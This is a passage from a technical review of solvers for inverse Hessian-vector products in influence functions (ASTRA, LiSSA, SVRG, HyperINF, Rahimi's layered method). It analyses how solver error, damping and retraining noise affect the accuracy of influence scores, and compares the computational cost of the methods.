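The first step gives exactly the EK-FAC answer. Later steps correct it using products with Gₜ, which don't depend on EK-FAC's assumptions. The expected estimate stops changing only at (G + λI)⁻¹v, so errors in P do not bias the limit. In practice, ASTRA starts directly from the EK-FAC answer and takes smaller steps.

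Wang and colleagues chose random batches over CG because CG performs poorly with noisy matrix-vector products. They note that their formulation also works with other optimisation algorithms. EK-FAC with CG on a fixed subsample would be a natural alternative, but they did not test it.

### Tests of ASTRA

Their main experiment covered seven settings:

| Data | Model | Training examples | Retrained models |
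|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete (regression) | fully connected | 896 | 10,000 |
| Parkinsons (regression) | fully connected | 5,280 | 10,000 |
| MNIST | fully connected | 6,144 | 5,000 |
| FashionMNIST | fully connected | 6,144 | 5,000 |
| FashionMNIST, 30% of labels random | fully connected | 6,144 | 5,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-9 (convolutional) | 3,072 | 5,000 |
| WikiText-2 | GPT-2 | 4,656 texts | 1,000 |

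The LDS for each setting used about 100 queries and 100 random half-size subsets, with 10 to 100 retraining runs per subset to average out the noise between runs. ASTRA and EK-FAC used the same damping λ, so λ can't explain a difference between their scores. For GPT-2, the influence calculation covered only the fully connected layers, not attention.

ASTRA had a higher LDS than EK-FAC in almost every setting. With one trained model, its LDS was about 0.5 in many settings. Averaging the scores from several models trained with different random seeds often raised the LDS to 0.6.

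The largest improvement was for the convolutional network, where the averaged ASTRA scores reached an LDS of 0.6, compared with 0.25 for EK-FAC. Convolutional layers are hard for EK-FAC because it needs two more assumptions about how gradients at different positions in an image are related. If the EK-FAC figure comes from a single model, part of the gap comes from averaging rather than the solver.

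Averaging also helped ASTRA more than it helped EK-FAC. On FashionMNIST, the benefit of a more accurate iHVP became much clearer after averaging. Wang and colleagues suggest that training randomness was the main limit on single-model scores there, so a better solver alone could not improve them much.

The ASTRA paper also uses ASTRA within SOURCE, which divides the training run into segments. Each of the three segments needs its own solve, so the extra computation triples. Scores again improved in most settings.

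A separate experiment compared ASTRA with LiSSA step by step, using one query in each of four settings (MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Concrete). ASTRA usually converged in fewer than 200 steps, while LiSSA's LDS rose slowly. The best candidate step size for ASTRA was 0.01 in all four settings, while for LiSSA it ranged from 0.01 to 1. This is good evidence that preconditioning makes the step size easier to choose, although the candidates were a factor of ten apart and the main experiment used different step sizes.

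### How much of the EK-FAC error ASTRA corrects

In the main experiment, the step size was proportional to λ in every setting, for example 0.1λ on MNIST and 0.01λ on CIFAR-10. This makes sense because EK-FAC can estimate zero curvature in a direction that has some. It then divides by only λ in that direction, so the preconditioned step is up to 1/λ times as long as the plain one. A step size proportional to λ cancels this factor.

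The drawback is slow progress elsewhere. Suppose a direction is an eigenvector of both G and P, and let m be its true damped curvature divided by the EK-FAC estimate. Each step then multiplies the error in that direction by 1 − ηm. On MNIST, η started at 0.00052 and halved every 50 steps, and momentum of 0.9 increased the effective step size roughly tenfold. The effective step sizes sum to about 0.49 over 200 steps, so the fraction of the error that remains is roughly exp(−0.49m).

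| True damped curvature relative to the EK-FAC estimate | Error remaining after 200 steps |
|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.8% |
| 2 times | 38% |
| half | 78% |
| a tenth | 95% |

With these settings, ASTRA therefore corrects large underestimates of curvature but leaves most overestimates uncorrected. On CIFAR-10 the step sizes add up to 0.13, so ASTRA removes 99% of the error only where the true curvature is at least about 35 times the estimate. The large gain on this dataset suggests that EK-FAC badly underestimates the curvature of some directions in convolutional layers. For GPT-2 the step sizes add up to about 30, which is enough to remove 95% of the error even where the true curvature is a tenth of the estimate.

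This calculation is rough, because the eigenvectors of G and P don't coincide in a real network. But it suggests that some of the ASTRA solves had not converged, and that longer runs might improve the scores further. Incomplete convergence might not be visible in the loss curves, since flat directions have little effect on q.

### What happens in low-curvature directions

In the test of flat directions mentioned earlier, Wang and colleagues also tracked along which directions the solvers had converged at each stage. They used the EK-FAC eigenvectors to define five nested subspaces, from the first, with eigenvalues above 0.1, to the last, with eigenvalues above 0.00001. As LiSSA and ASTRA ran on MNIST and FashionMNIST, the researchers projected each estimate onto each subspace and recorded the value of the quadratic and the LDS. They used a small damping of λ = 0.0001 because a larger one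 would have hidden the effect of the flat directions.

With LiSSA, the quadratic objective levelled off first in the steepest subspace and later in the flatter ones. The LDS kept rising after the steep directions had converged, and the scores from all directions exceeded those from the steep ones alone by a growing margin. The same pattern was much weaker with ASTRA.

The best LiSSA step size on MNIST in this test was 0.1. With it, a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.1 needs about 460 steps to come within 1% of its solution. A direction with an eigenvalue of 0.001 needs about 42,000 steps and is only 2% complete after 200. A LiSSA run that stops after a few hundred steps therefore omits most of the contribution of directions that matter for the LDS. At 200 steps, the hidden damping of 1/(ηT) is 0.05, which is 500 times the stated λ.

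The same result counts against methods that compress gradients by keeping only the steepest directions. The evidence is limited because the subspaces come from EK-FAC and only approximate the true ones, and because both networks are small and fully connected. The unusually small λ also exaggerates ASTRA's advantage over LiSSA, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

### Variance reduction with SVRG

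Preconditioning equalises the convergence rates but doesn't remove the sampling noise that keeps LiSSA's estimate fluctuating near the solution. Stochastic variance-reduced gradient (SVRG) reduces this noise as the estimate improves.

SVRG works in rounds. At the start of each round, it saves the current estimate as w and computes Hw over the full training set. Each step then draws a random example i and applies

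u ← u − η[Hᵢ(u − w) + Hw − v].

The bracket has expected value Hu − v, as in LiSSA. Its noise is (Hᵢ − H)(u − w), which vanishes as u and w both approach s. Since the Hessian products are linear in u, each step needs only one single-example product.

In the earlier one-parameter model with curvatures 1 and 3, a long LiSSA run has a standard deviation of 0.085. SVRG with the same step size and 20 steps per round has a typical error of 0.085 after the first round, 0.014 after the second and 0.0024 after the third.

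Fisher and colleagues also derive counts of single-example products for SVRG. The table compares them with the earlier counts for CG and SGD. Here ε, σ² and κ mean the same as before, with κ based on a bound for any single example. The last two columns leave out constants and logarithms and use n = 55,000, the number of digit images in Koh and Liang's experiment.

| Method | Products needed | κ = 10,000 | κ = 1,000,000 |
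|---|---|---|---|
| CG | n√κ log(1/ε) | 5.5 million | 55 million |
| SGD (LiSSA) | σ²/ε + κ log(κ/ε) | σ²/ε + 10,000 | σ²/ε + 1 million |
| SVRG | (n + κ) log(κ/ε) | 65,000 | 1.06 million |
| Accelerated SVRG | (n + √(nκ)) log(κ/ε) | 78,000 | 290,000 |

SGD remains the best choice for a rough answer on a large dataset, but reducing its squared error tenfold multiplies the first term by ten. The same reduction adds only a constant amount of work for SVRG, so SVRG is better for precise answers. Accelerated SVRG, which extrapolates from earlier estimates, helps when κ is larger than n.

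By these bounds, CG requires less computation than ordinary SVRG only when κ exceeds roughly n², or 3 billion in this example. This comparison probably underestimates CG, because the √κ bound does not account for clustered eigenvalues. A product over the full dataset is also easy to split across GPUs, whereas SVRG steps must run sequentially.

The bounds assume a convex loss, a known limit on the curvature of each example, and a positive smallest eigenvalue of H. A damped Gauss-Newton system meets these conditions if the curvature limit holds, but κ is then about that limit divided by λ, which can be very large.

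### Does the extra precision matter?

Fisher and colleagues argue that SVRG gains little when the goal is to learn about the population from which the data were drawn. Reducing the sampling error to ε requires a dataset whose size grows as 1/ε. The computation for SVRG then grows as 1/ε, as it does for SGD, and SVRG needs less computation than SGD only if σ² is large. The corresponding bound for CG is worse than SVRG's by a factor of about √κ. This part of the analysis further assumes that the curvature does not change too quickly with the parameters and that the gradients and Hessians of individual examples do not vary too much. These assumptions hold for generalised linear models.

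Their experiments with language models are consistent with this. They fine-tuned BART-base to answer questions and DistilGPT-2 to continue texts, using subsets of different sizes, and took the influence computed from the largest subset (5,000 and 2,000 examples, respectively) as the population value. The Hessians had negative eigenvalues, so they added the smallest damping that kept the quadratic bounded below during the SGD run. SGD and SVRG had nearly the same error.

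That result doesn't show that the two methods solve the system equally well, because the measured error includes the difference between a small training subset and the full training set, which no solver can remove. On the question-answering task, the measured error fell tenfold as the subsets grew from 40 to 300 examples, so sampling error probably accounted for most of it. SVRG could still have an advantage when computing influence for a particular model and its actual training set, but this experiment didn't test that.

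### HyperINF and the Schulz iteration

LiSSA adds one term of the Neumann series per step. The Schulz iteration doubles the number of terms at each step, but it computes the whole inverse instead of its product with one vector. For a matrix A and a current guess X at its inverse, the update is

X ← X(2I − AX).

Let R = I − AX be the error of the guess. The update can be written as X(I + R), and AX = I − R, so the new error is

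I − (I − R)(I + R) = R².

Each step squares the error matrix. If the matrix's norm starts below 1, it converges to zero quadratically (0.1 becomes 0.01, then 0.0001). Starting from X = ηI, k steps give the sum of the first 2ᵏ terms of the Neumann series. In the running example with η = 0.1, nine steps (512 terms) bring the flattest direction within 1% of its exact value, while the plain recursion needs 460 steps.

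The disadvantage is that each step multiplies full p-by-p matrices, which is as impractical for a large network as inverting H directly.

Zhou, Fan and Jaggi (2025), in *HyperINF*, shrink the curvature matrix before inverting it. They fine-tune models with LoRA and treat each adapter matrix separately. The gradient of an adapter matrix with d rows and 16 columns has 16d entries, so its full curvature matrix would have (16d)² entries. They assume that the gradient's columns are independent and identically distributed with mean zero, which reduces the curvature matrix to a single d-by-d matrix shared by all the columns. This takes 1/256 of the memory of the full matrix.

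That assumption is convenient but hard to justify, since the 16 columns belong to the same layer and respond to the same inputs. The method also computes gradients with the true training labels, whereas EK-FAC draws labels from the model's predictions. The result is therefore still approximate, even though the method solves the small system exactly.

### The stability comparison with LiSSA

To test stability, Zhou and colleagues generated n random vectors of length d, averaged their outer products, and added damping of 0.01. They varied d from 512 to 4,096 and n from 200 to 12,800. The Schulz iteration reached a small error within about 20 steps in every case. LiSSA converged only when n was large compared with d; otherwise, its error grew exponentially. They suggest that LiSSA is sensitive to its starting point.

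The step size is a better explanation than the starting point, which in exact arithmetic has no effect on whether a linear recursion converges. The version of LiSSA tested has no scale factor, so η = 1 and it can converge only if the largest eigenvalue is below 2. For standard normal vectors, the largest eigenvalue is close to (1 + √(d/n))², which is below 2 only if n is at least about six times d. This fits the reported pattern. With 200 vectors of length 512, the largest eigenvalue is about 6.8, so each step multiplies the error along the corresponding eigenvector by about −5.8.

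The Schulz iteration started from X = 0.0005 I, which acts like a step size of 0.0005 and is safe for eigenvalues up to 4,000. The test therefore compared a scaled Schulz iteration with unscaled LiSSA. With η = 0.15, LiSSA would also converge in the last example, although the flattest directions would need about 3,100 steps to come within 1%. The test still shows how much faster the Schulz iteration is on an ill-conditioned matrix.

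A second test used influence scores to find wrong labels. Zhou and colleagues flipped 20% of the labels in six language tasks, fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on each, and inspected the 20% of examples with the most suspicious scores. On average, HyperINF found 58% of the flipped labels, plain gradient dot products found 50%, and LiSSA found 36%. However, LiSSA ran for only 10 steps, while HyperINF ran for 25, which is equivalent to more than 33 million terms of the Neumann series. Since the LiSSA recursion starts from the query gradient, its initial ranking was the same as that of the dot products, and later steps made it worse. Either too large a step size or noise would explain this.

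At these sizes, the Schulz iteration may not be necessary. Zhou and colleagues report that 20 steps on a 4,096-by-4,096 matrix took 0.001 seconds on an A100 GPU, while PyTorch's direct inverse took 0.07 seconds. But the 20 steps require about 5.5 × 10¹² operations, more than an A100 can complete in 0.001 seconds, so the timer probably stopped before the GPU had finished. The direct inverse was also slightly more accurate, and 0.07 seconds is fast enough for a calculation done once per layer. HyperINF's advantage seems to come from the smaller matrix rather than the Schulz iteration.

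### An exact solver for deep, narrow networks

Rahimi's January 2026 method solves (H + λI)s = v without iterating, so its running time doesn't depend on κ. It relies on each layer of a network receiving input only from the layer before it.

H is dense because a change to one layer's weights affects the gradients of all the others. These effects pass only through the activations sent forward and the derivatives sent back. Rahimi treats these quantities as additional unknowns, alongside the entries of s. The system becomes larger, but most of its matrix entries are zero. When the unknowns are grouped by layer, each layer's equations involve only its own unknowns and those of its immediate neighbours. A program can then eliminate the layers one by one in a forward sweep and recover the solution in a backward sweep, much like backpropagation.

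For a network with 100 layers, each with 20 inputs, 20 outputs and 420 parameters, inverting the full Hessian takes on the order of 42,000³, or 7 × 10¹³, operations. The layered method takes about 100 × 420³, or 7 × 10⁹, which is 10,000 times fewer. This ratio grows with the square of the number of layers.

The computation still grows with the cube of the number of parameters in a layer. The second layer of the MNIST network has 131,328 parameters and would need about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations and 69 gigabytes for a single block. A layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, a common size in language models, has 17 million parameters and would need about 5 × 10²¹ operations.

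A more basic obstacle for influence functions is that Rahimi derives the method for the loss on a single input, while influence scores need the Hessian of the average loss over n examples. Solving separately for each example and averaging the results would give the wrong vector, as it does for small batches. Treating the whole training set as one large input would be correct, but it would multiply the number of activations in each layer by n, and the computation also grows with the cube of that number.

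Rahimi also warns that the elimination step is prone to numerical instability and suggests a standard solver for banded matrices instead. The paper reports no experiments. Rahimi intends the method as a preconditioner for training very deep networks, where the Hessian of a single input or a small batch might be enough.

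## How solver error affects influence scores

An influence score can be wrong because the solver's solution to the linear system is inaccurate, or because even the exact solution predicts the effect of retraining poorly. Comparing scores with retrained models measures both errors together. Separating them requires either an exact solve, which is feasible only for very small models, or a comparison with a quantity closer to what the influence formula predicts.

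### Koh and Liang's retraining tests

Koh and Liang tested influence scores on a logistic regression for MNIST digits, where they had reason to expect small errors. They picked a misclassified test image, took the 500 training images with the largest scores in absolute value, and retrained without each one in turn. The predicted changes in test loss closely matched the actual changes when CG solved the system exactly. They also matched when LiSSA used 10 repeats of 5,000 single-example steps, so LiSSA's error mattered little on this convex model.

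For the convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, CG with λ = 0.01 gave the correlation of 0.86 mentioned earlier. The test didn't compare CG with an exact solution, so how much of the shortfall from a perfect correlation came from CG is unknown. An exact solution would have been easy to compute, since this network's Hessian has only 6.8 million entries.

Both tests used only examples with large scores, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. Suppose half of the selected examples are helpful and half harmful, and that predicted and actual effects vary independently around +1 for one half and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The predictions then give only the sign of each effect, but the correlation across all the examples is still 0.92.

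Bae and colleagues later traced a reported advantage of LiSSA over CG in Koh and Liang's work to the software, which applied different damping to the two solvers. The two methods were therefore solving different systems, so the comparison did not show which solver was more accurate.

### Exact and stochastic solves on Iris

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, compared the two kinds of solve directly. They trained small networks, whose exact Hessians are easy to invert, on Iris, a dataset of 150 flowers with four measurements each. For the test flower with the highest loss, they took the top sixth of the training examples and deleted them one at a time, each time continuing training from the final parameters for 7,500 steps.

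Scores from LiSSA had only slightly lower rank correlations with retraining results than scores from the exact inverse Hessian, but the gap was larger in deeper networks. This fits the theory of LiSSA, because the Hessian's largest eigenvalue also rose with depth, and a larger eigenvalue requires a smaller step size η.

The much larger effects in this experiment appeared with the exact Hessian, so LiSSA can't have caused them. A network with one hidden layer of five units had a rank correlation of 0.97 when trained with weight decay (a penalty on the squared size of the weights) and 0.51 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and networks with eight layers had considerably lower correlations than shallow ones.

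Without weight decay the Hessian was singular, so Basu and colleagues added damping of 0.001 to make it invertible. The exact solution can multiply a gradient component along a flat direction by up to 1,000. Retraining cannot move the parameters that far in 7,500 steps; plain gradient descent with a step size of 0.01, for example, would multiply the same component by at most 75. This may explain why the predicted parameter changes deviated so much more from the actual ones in this network. A more accurate solver would not help here, and one that stopped early might agree better with retraining.

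### Larger image networks

Basu and colleagues then tested larger networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using LiSSA for the large models. For each network they chose a test image, deleted each of the 40 most influential training images in turn, and continued training for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives some of their rank correlations.

| Data and network | Highest-loss test image | Median-loss test image | Highest-loss image, no weight decay |
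|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional network | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| MNIST, LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| MNIST, ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| CIFAR-10, LeNet | 0.69 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG13 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.42 | 0.26 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.14 |

The correlations clearly decline overall from small to large networks, but many individual differences are uncertain. With 40 examples, a true correlation of zero would produce values between roughly −0.3 and 0.3 about 95% of the time. All three values for ResNet-50 on MNIST are within that range. Weight decay had no consistent effect, since VGG13 and ResNet-18 had higher correlations on CIFAR-10 without it.

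The rank correlation also depended on the choice of examples. For the small convolutional network, it ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 across test images. It fell sharply when Basu and colleagues deleted training images from the 30th percentile of the scores instead of the top.

LiSSA may partly explain the low values in the larger networks. The weight decay of 0.001 adds only about 0.002 to each eigenvalue, so if the largest eigenvalue were 270, as Klochkov and Liu later estimated for ResNet-18 on ImageNet, LiSSA would need well over 100,000 steps to converge along the flattest directions. But without an exact solve for these networks, the experiment can't separate solver error from the failures that Basu and colleagues had already found on Iris.

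The ImageNet result is even harder to attribute. Basu and colleagues took the 50 most influential training images for each of two test images, and retrained ResNet-50 for two epochs without each training image in turn. The correlations between the influence scores and the resulting changes in loss were below 0.15. But when they trained for two more epochs on all the data, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679 and the loss on the other rose by 0.066. Removing one of 1.2 million images is unlikely to change the loss by anywhere near 0.679, so even perfect scores could have had a correlation close to zero.

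### The reply by Epifano and colleagues

In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano and colleagues (2023) repeated the Iris experiment 50 times for each network size. They found no significant effect of width or depth on the rank correlation, and suggested that the earlier trend came from too few repetitions. The largest eigenvalue still rose with network size, so by their account high curvature alone doesn't make the scores worse.

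The repetitions are an improvement, but Epifano and colleagues also ran an easier experiment. They computed gradients for only the last layer and retrained only that layer. With the earlier layers frozen, the last layer is a logistic regression on fixed features, so its loss is convex however deep the network is. If Basu and colleagues used all the layers, as their description suggests, the two experiments don't contradict each other. Epifano and colleagues also deleted the 40 training examples with the highest loss, whereas the original experiment used the most influential ones.

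They also criticised rank correlation. In one of their examples, a small Iris network and a larger MNIST network both reached about 0.85, but the predicted changes closely followed the actual ones only on Iris, and even there only after allowing for a difference in scale. The criticism is fair for high correlations, but it doesn't explain low ones, which mean that the predicted order disagrees with retraining.

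Their objection to the retraining procedure is stronger. During retraining, the loss on the Iris test flower changed smoothly, while the loss on the MNIST test image changed erratically, which suggests that the network had left its original minimum. They also note that one deletion changes an example's weight by 1/150 on Iris but only 1/60,000 on MNIST, so the signal shrinks as the dataset grows.

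Epifano and colleagues' own tests on larger models still gave poor results. Over ten repetitions, the correlation was significant for a small fully connected network on MNIST but not for LeNet or VGG13. They conclude that the accuracy of influence functions is unknown because the validation is flawed. That seems right for the large networks, but the effect of weight decay on Iris remains, and they also found that scores were more accurate in regularised models.

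### Five sources of disagreement

Bae and colleagues measured the solver's contribution by changing one part of the problem at a time, starting with full retraining and ending with LiSSA's answer. They named the distance between each result and the next:

- The **warm-start gap** is the difference between retraining from the original initial weights and retraining from the final ones.
- The **proximity gap** comes from adding the damping penalty, (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖², to the retraining objective.
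- The **non-convergence gap** comes from replacing the training loss with the PBRF objective, for which the current parameters are already optimal.
- The **linearisation error** is the difference between the PBRF and its first-order approximation, which is the exact damped influence formula.
- The **solver error** is the difference between that exact formula and the vector LiSSA returns.

They deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time, and measured each distance by how much the network's outputs on the training set differed. They ran LiSSA with the Gauss-Newton matrix, five repeats, and 5,000 or 10,000 steps. The last column of the table is the solver error divided by the sum of all five distances.

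| Model and data | Warm start | Proximity | Non-convergence | Linearisation | Solver | Solver share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.6% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.208 | 0.006 | 0.211 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.2% |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.7 | 14.3 | 11.4 | 0.000 | 0.307 | 0.7% |
| LeNet, MNIST | 7.43 | 5.39 | 3.75 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.01% |
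| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 5.83 | 4.44 | 3.28 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.02% |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.9 | 30.8 | 61.7 | 5.00 | 3.32 | 2.1% |

The solver's share was at most about 2% in every case. Using H instead of G raised it to 9% on Concrete, but that solver error also included the difference between the two matrices. For logistic regression, all five distances were zero to three decimal places.

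Bae and colleagues reached the same conclusion from correlations for the test loss. The table compares influence scores with three kinds of retraining on MNIST.

| Network | Retraining from initial weights (Pearson) | Retraining from final weights (Pearson) | PBRF (Pearson) | PBRF (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
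| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The same LiSSA scores look useless in the first two columns and mostly accurate in the last two. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions are good estimates of a different quantity from the one people usually want. For this reason they call the first three distances gaps instead of errors, but they are still errors for someone who wants to know what full retraining would do.

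A further experiment corrected retraining for the effect of training longer by continuing training twice, once on all the data and once without the chosen example, and taking the difference. With the solver unchanged, the correlation between retraining results and influence scores rose from 0.21 to 0.73 on MNIST, from 0.05 to 0.69 on FashionMNIST and from 0.44 to 0.92 on Energy, a regression dataset. This is good evidence that continued training, not LiSSA, caused much of the disagreement in tests like those of Basu and colleagues.

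### Why the solver's share may be too low

The measured solver error is probably an underestimate, because Bae and colleagues approximated the exact formula by training on the linearised objective for half as many epochs as the original run. LiSSA minimises the same quadratic, so its answer can agree with this approximation even if neither has converged. Klochkov and Liu's PBRF comparison has the same weakness.

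LiSSA had almost certainly not converged along the flattest directions. For the fully connected networks, λ was 0.001, T was 5,000, and the candidate scales ranged from 10 to 500. With these settings, LiSSA reaches about 39% of the solution along those directions at a scale of 10, and about 1% at a scale of 500.

Measuring distance by the training outputs also hides this kind of error. For squared error, a parameter shift Δ changes the outputs by a root-mean-square amount of √(ΔᵀGΔ), which gives little weight to directions with low curvature. Suppose the running example has G = diag(10, 1, 0.1) and we delete the training example with gradient g = (5, 0, −0.1). The exact shift is proportional to (0.5, 0, −1). If a solver returns (0.5, 0, −0.1), its error is 80% as long as the exact shift but changes the outputs only 18% as much. For the query gradient v = (1, 1, 1), the score is 0.4 instead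 of −0.5.

LeNet may be a real case of this problem. Its solver and linearisation errors were negligible in the decomposition, but its scores had a rank correlation of only 0.52 with the PBRF. With about 20 deletions, chance could explain part of the low correlation, as could an inaccurate PBRF. Still, a tiny distance between training outputs doesn't guarantee the right ranking for a test example.

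Bae and colleagues found that a larger damping term λ reduces the solver and linearisation errors but increases the proximity gap. A user can therefore make the solver error almost as small as desired by raising λ, which makes the linear system easier to solve.

### What better curvature does to the LDS

The solver appears to matter more in experiments that measure the LDS. ASTRA's more accurate solves raised the LDS in almost every setting that Wang and colleagues tested. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025) removed the solver and varied only the curvature matrix. They trained small tanh networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels, and inverted every matrix using its eigenvectors, without damping. Each LDS value required about 5,000 retrained models.

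One study compared the Hessian (H) with four increasingly rough approximations: the Gauss-Newton matrix (G), G without the interactions between layers, EK-FAC, and K-FAC. K-FAC is the predecessor of EK-FAC and estimates the curvature along each direction less accurately. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) generally followed the same order, with H highest and K-FAC lowest. The differences were larger in deeper networks and smaller near the end of training.

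An unfinished LiSSA run also uses an approximate inverse, so these results suggest that solver error should lower the LDS too. The size of the drop depends on the kind of error. Hong and colleagues measured each approximation's error by the residual of the linear system, which is the distance between v and H times the computed iHVP. After 10 epochs, replacing H with G accounted for only 3.5% of the increase in this error between H and K-FAC, but for 72% of the loss in LDS. The step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounted for 60% of the increase in error and 18% of the loss in LDS. As with CG, a small residual does not guarantee accurate scores.

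The high LDS of H early in training is surprising because the inverse of H kept the negative eigenvalues, and along the corresponding eigenvectors the influence formula predicts movement towards a maximum of the loss. Hong and colleagues discarded all eigenvalues smaller in magnitude than 0.0001 and tried no other cutoff, so the result might depend on that choice. They also tested only one small dataset and no convolutional networks or transformers.

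### Why the yardstick changes the verdict

Deleting one example is a poor test of a solver because noise in retraining can hide the difference between a good solve and a bad one. Suppose LiSSA's scores have a correlation of 0.8 with the exact scores, and the exact scores would predict retraining perfectly without noise. If only 4% of the variance in the measured changes comes from the deletions, the expected correlation with the measurements is √0.04 = 0.20 for the exact scores and 0.16 for LiSSA's. That difference is too small to detect reliably with 40 deletions.

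The LDS removes half of the training set at once and averages over several training runs. If the choice of data then accounts for 90% of the variance, the same calculation gives 0.95 for the exact scores and 0.76 for LiSSA. Only this second test can reveal the solver error, although the error is the same in both.

The PBRF avoids most of this noise and is the most direct test of a solver, provided its fine-tuning runs to convergence. But it uses the same λ as the influence formula, so it can't reveal a poor choice of damping. The LDS can, because retraining uses neither λ nor G. A solver can therefore do well against the PBRF and badly on the LDS.

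Practical tasks can be even less sensitive to solver error. Bae and colleagues gave 10% of the examples in a small MNIST training set random labels, then ranked every example by its influence on its own loss. The top 20% of the PBRF's ranking contained more than 80% of the wrong labels, and influence functions did about as well. Wrongly labelled examples tend to have large gradients, so even a crude solve would give many of them high scores. The only baseline was random checking, so the test doesn't show that curvature was necessary.

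### LiSSA against gradient dot products

The dot product v · gᵢ ignores curvature and needs no solver. A gradient descent step on example i with step size η lowers the query's loss by about η v · gᵢ, and *TracIn* (2020) sums these reductions over the training run. *Under the Influence* (2026) uses a simpler version with only the final parameters and a constant step size, which is equivalent to replacing H with the identity matrix. It then compares compressed gradients by cosine similarity.

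Koh and Liang showed that gradient dot products can make harmful training examples appear helpful. In a logistic regression that classifies handwritten 1s and 7s, each gradient is the image multiplied by a number whose sign depends only on the label. Pixel values are never negative, so the dot product between two images' gradients is never negative if their labels match and never positive if they differ. Every training 7 therefore appears helpful for a test 7, and every training 1 appears harmful. When Koh and Liang computed influence scores, which include H⁻¹, they found that many of the 7s were harmful.

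Despite this limitation, Wang and colleagues note that LiSSA has scored below dot products in several public comparisons, including Zhou and colleagues' search for flipped labels.

With a large enough damping λ, exact influence scores rank training examples as dot products do, so the best λ must do at least as well as dot products on any measure that depends only on the ranking. If LiSSA does worse than dot products, either its λ was a poor choice for that measure or it did not solve the system accurately.

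A step size slightly above the limit is enough to make LiSSA worse. In the running example, with H = diag(10, 1, 0.1), the step-size limit is 0.2, and the usual training example has a dot product of 4.9 and an exact score of −0.5. With η = 0.21, LiSSA gives a score of −3.2 after 20 steps and 3.8 after 21. The ranking then depends mostly on the steepest direction and on whether the number of steps, T, is odd or even. Sampling noise can distort the scores similarly when batches are too small, while dot products have neither problem.

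Differences in tuning explain much of the conflict between the studies. Bae and colleagues tuned the scale until LiSSA converged and ran it for thousands of steps, while Zhou and colleagues stopped after 10 steps and used a version with no scale factor. The first study shows that a carefully tuned LiSSA can come close to the PBRF. The second is mainly evidence that LiSSA can be worse than no solver when it is badly tuned.

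Even an accurate solve may not beat dot products if λ is too small for the test used to judge the scores. In the Iris network without weight decay, the exact solution can exaggerate flat directions compared with a short retraining run. Dot products could do better on such a test because they give flat directions no extra weight. Wang and colleagues found that flat directions raised the LDS in their networks in a test with λ = 0.0001. The two findings are compatible because the useful amount of weight on flat directions depends on how far training moves the parameters along them.

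The most informative experiment, which still seems to be missing, would run LiSSA on the digit networks of Hong and colleagues with λ fixed and T increasing, and measure how much LDS improves as solver error falls. These networks have only a few thousand parameters, so an exact solve is easy and thousands of retraining runs are feasible. Repeating the test for several values of λ would show whether the solver or the damping matters more.

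## Cost per query and the limits on model size

An influence query requires one solve for the iHVP, plus a gradient for each training example scored. For a single query on a large language model, the gradients usually take more computation than the solve. But LiSSA and CG have to repeat the solve for every new query, while newer methods process the curvature once and reuse it.

### Counting products and gradients

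| Computation | Amount |
|---|---|
| LiSSA solve | r × T × B single-example products |
| CG solve on the full dataset | iterations × n single-example products |
| CG solve on a fixed subsample of B examples | iterations × B single-example products |
| Scoring m training examples | m gradients |

One Hessian-vector product takes about as much computation as 1.7 to 4 gradients, depending on the method and the software. The number of parameters, p, affects products and gradients similarly, so it has little effect on how long solving takes relative to scoring, but it does affect total time and memory.

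### CG and LiSSA on ResNet-50

Klochkov and Liu estimated a largest eigenvalue of 470 for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images. With their damping of λ = 5, the condition number is (470 + 5)/5 = 95. The CG bound then guarantees an error of at most 1% after 26 iterations. Each iteration passes through the whole training set, so the solve takes about 33 million matrix-vector products, each on a single image.

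Their recommended LiSSA settings are 200 steps with a minimum batch size of 5, for a total of 1,000 products. As noted earlier, the batch size looks like a mistake. Their formula gives about 90, which raises the total to 18,000. Two hundred steps also leave about 13% of the initial error along the flattest directions. Reducing this to 1% takes about 440 steps, or 39,000 products, which is still about 850 times fewer than CG requires.

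This comparison leaves out LiSSA's sampling error, which further steps don't reduce. Let a be the average curvature along the solution, sᵀGs/‖s‖². With the minimum batch size, Klochkov and Liu's theorem limits the squared sampling error to roughly a/(2λ) times the squared length of s. If a is 0.1, the error can be as large as 10%. Reducing the limit to 1% takes a batch 100 times as large, or 100 repeats, which brings the total to 3.9 million products, about an eighth of the CG total. CG has the advantage when more precision is needed. For an error of 0.1%, it would need only 11 or 12 more iterations, while LiSSA would need another hundredfold increase in products.

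The number of LiSSA steps grows in proportion to the ratio (λmax + λ)/λ, which is close to λmax/λ when the damping is weak. The number of CG iterations grows only with the square root of this ratio. The table shows the requirements for 1% error on ResNet-50, using a LiSSA batch size of 90 and ignoring sampling error.

| λ | CG iterations | CG products | LiSSA steps | LiSSA products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
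| 5 | 26 | 33 million | 440 | 39,000 |
| 0.5 | 82 | 105 million | 4,300 | 390,000 |
| 0.05 | 257 | 329 million | 43,000 | 3.9 million |

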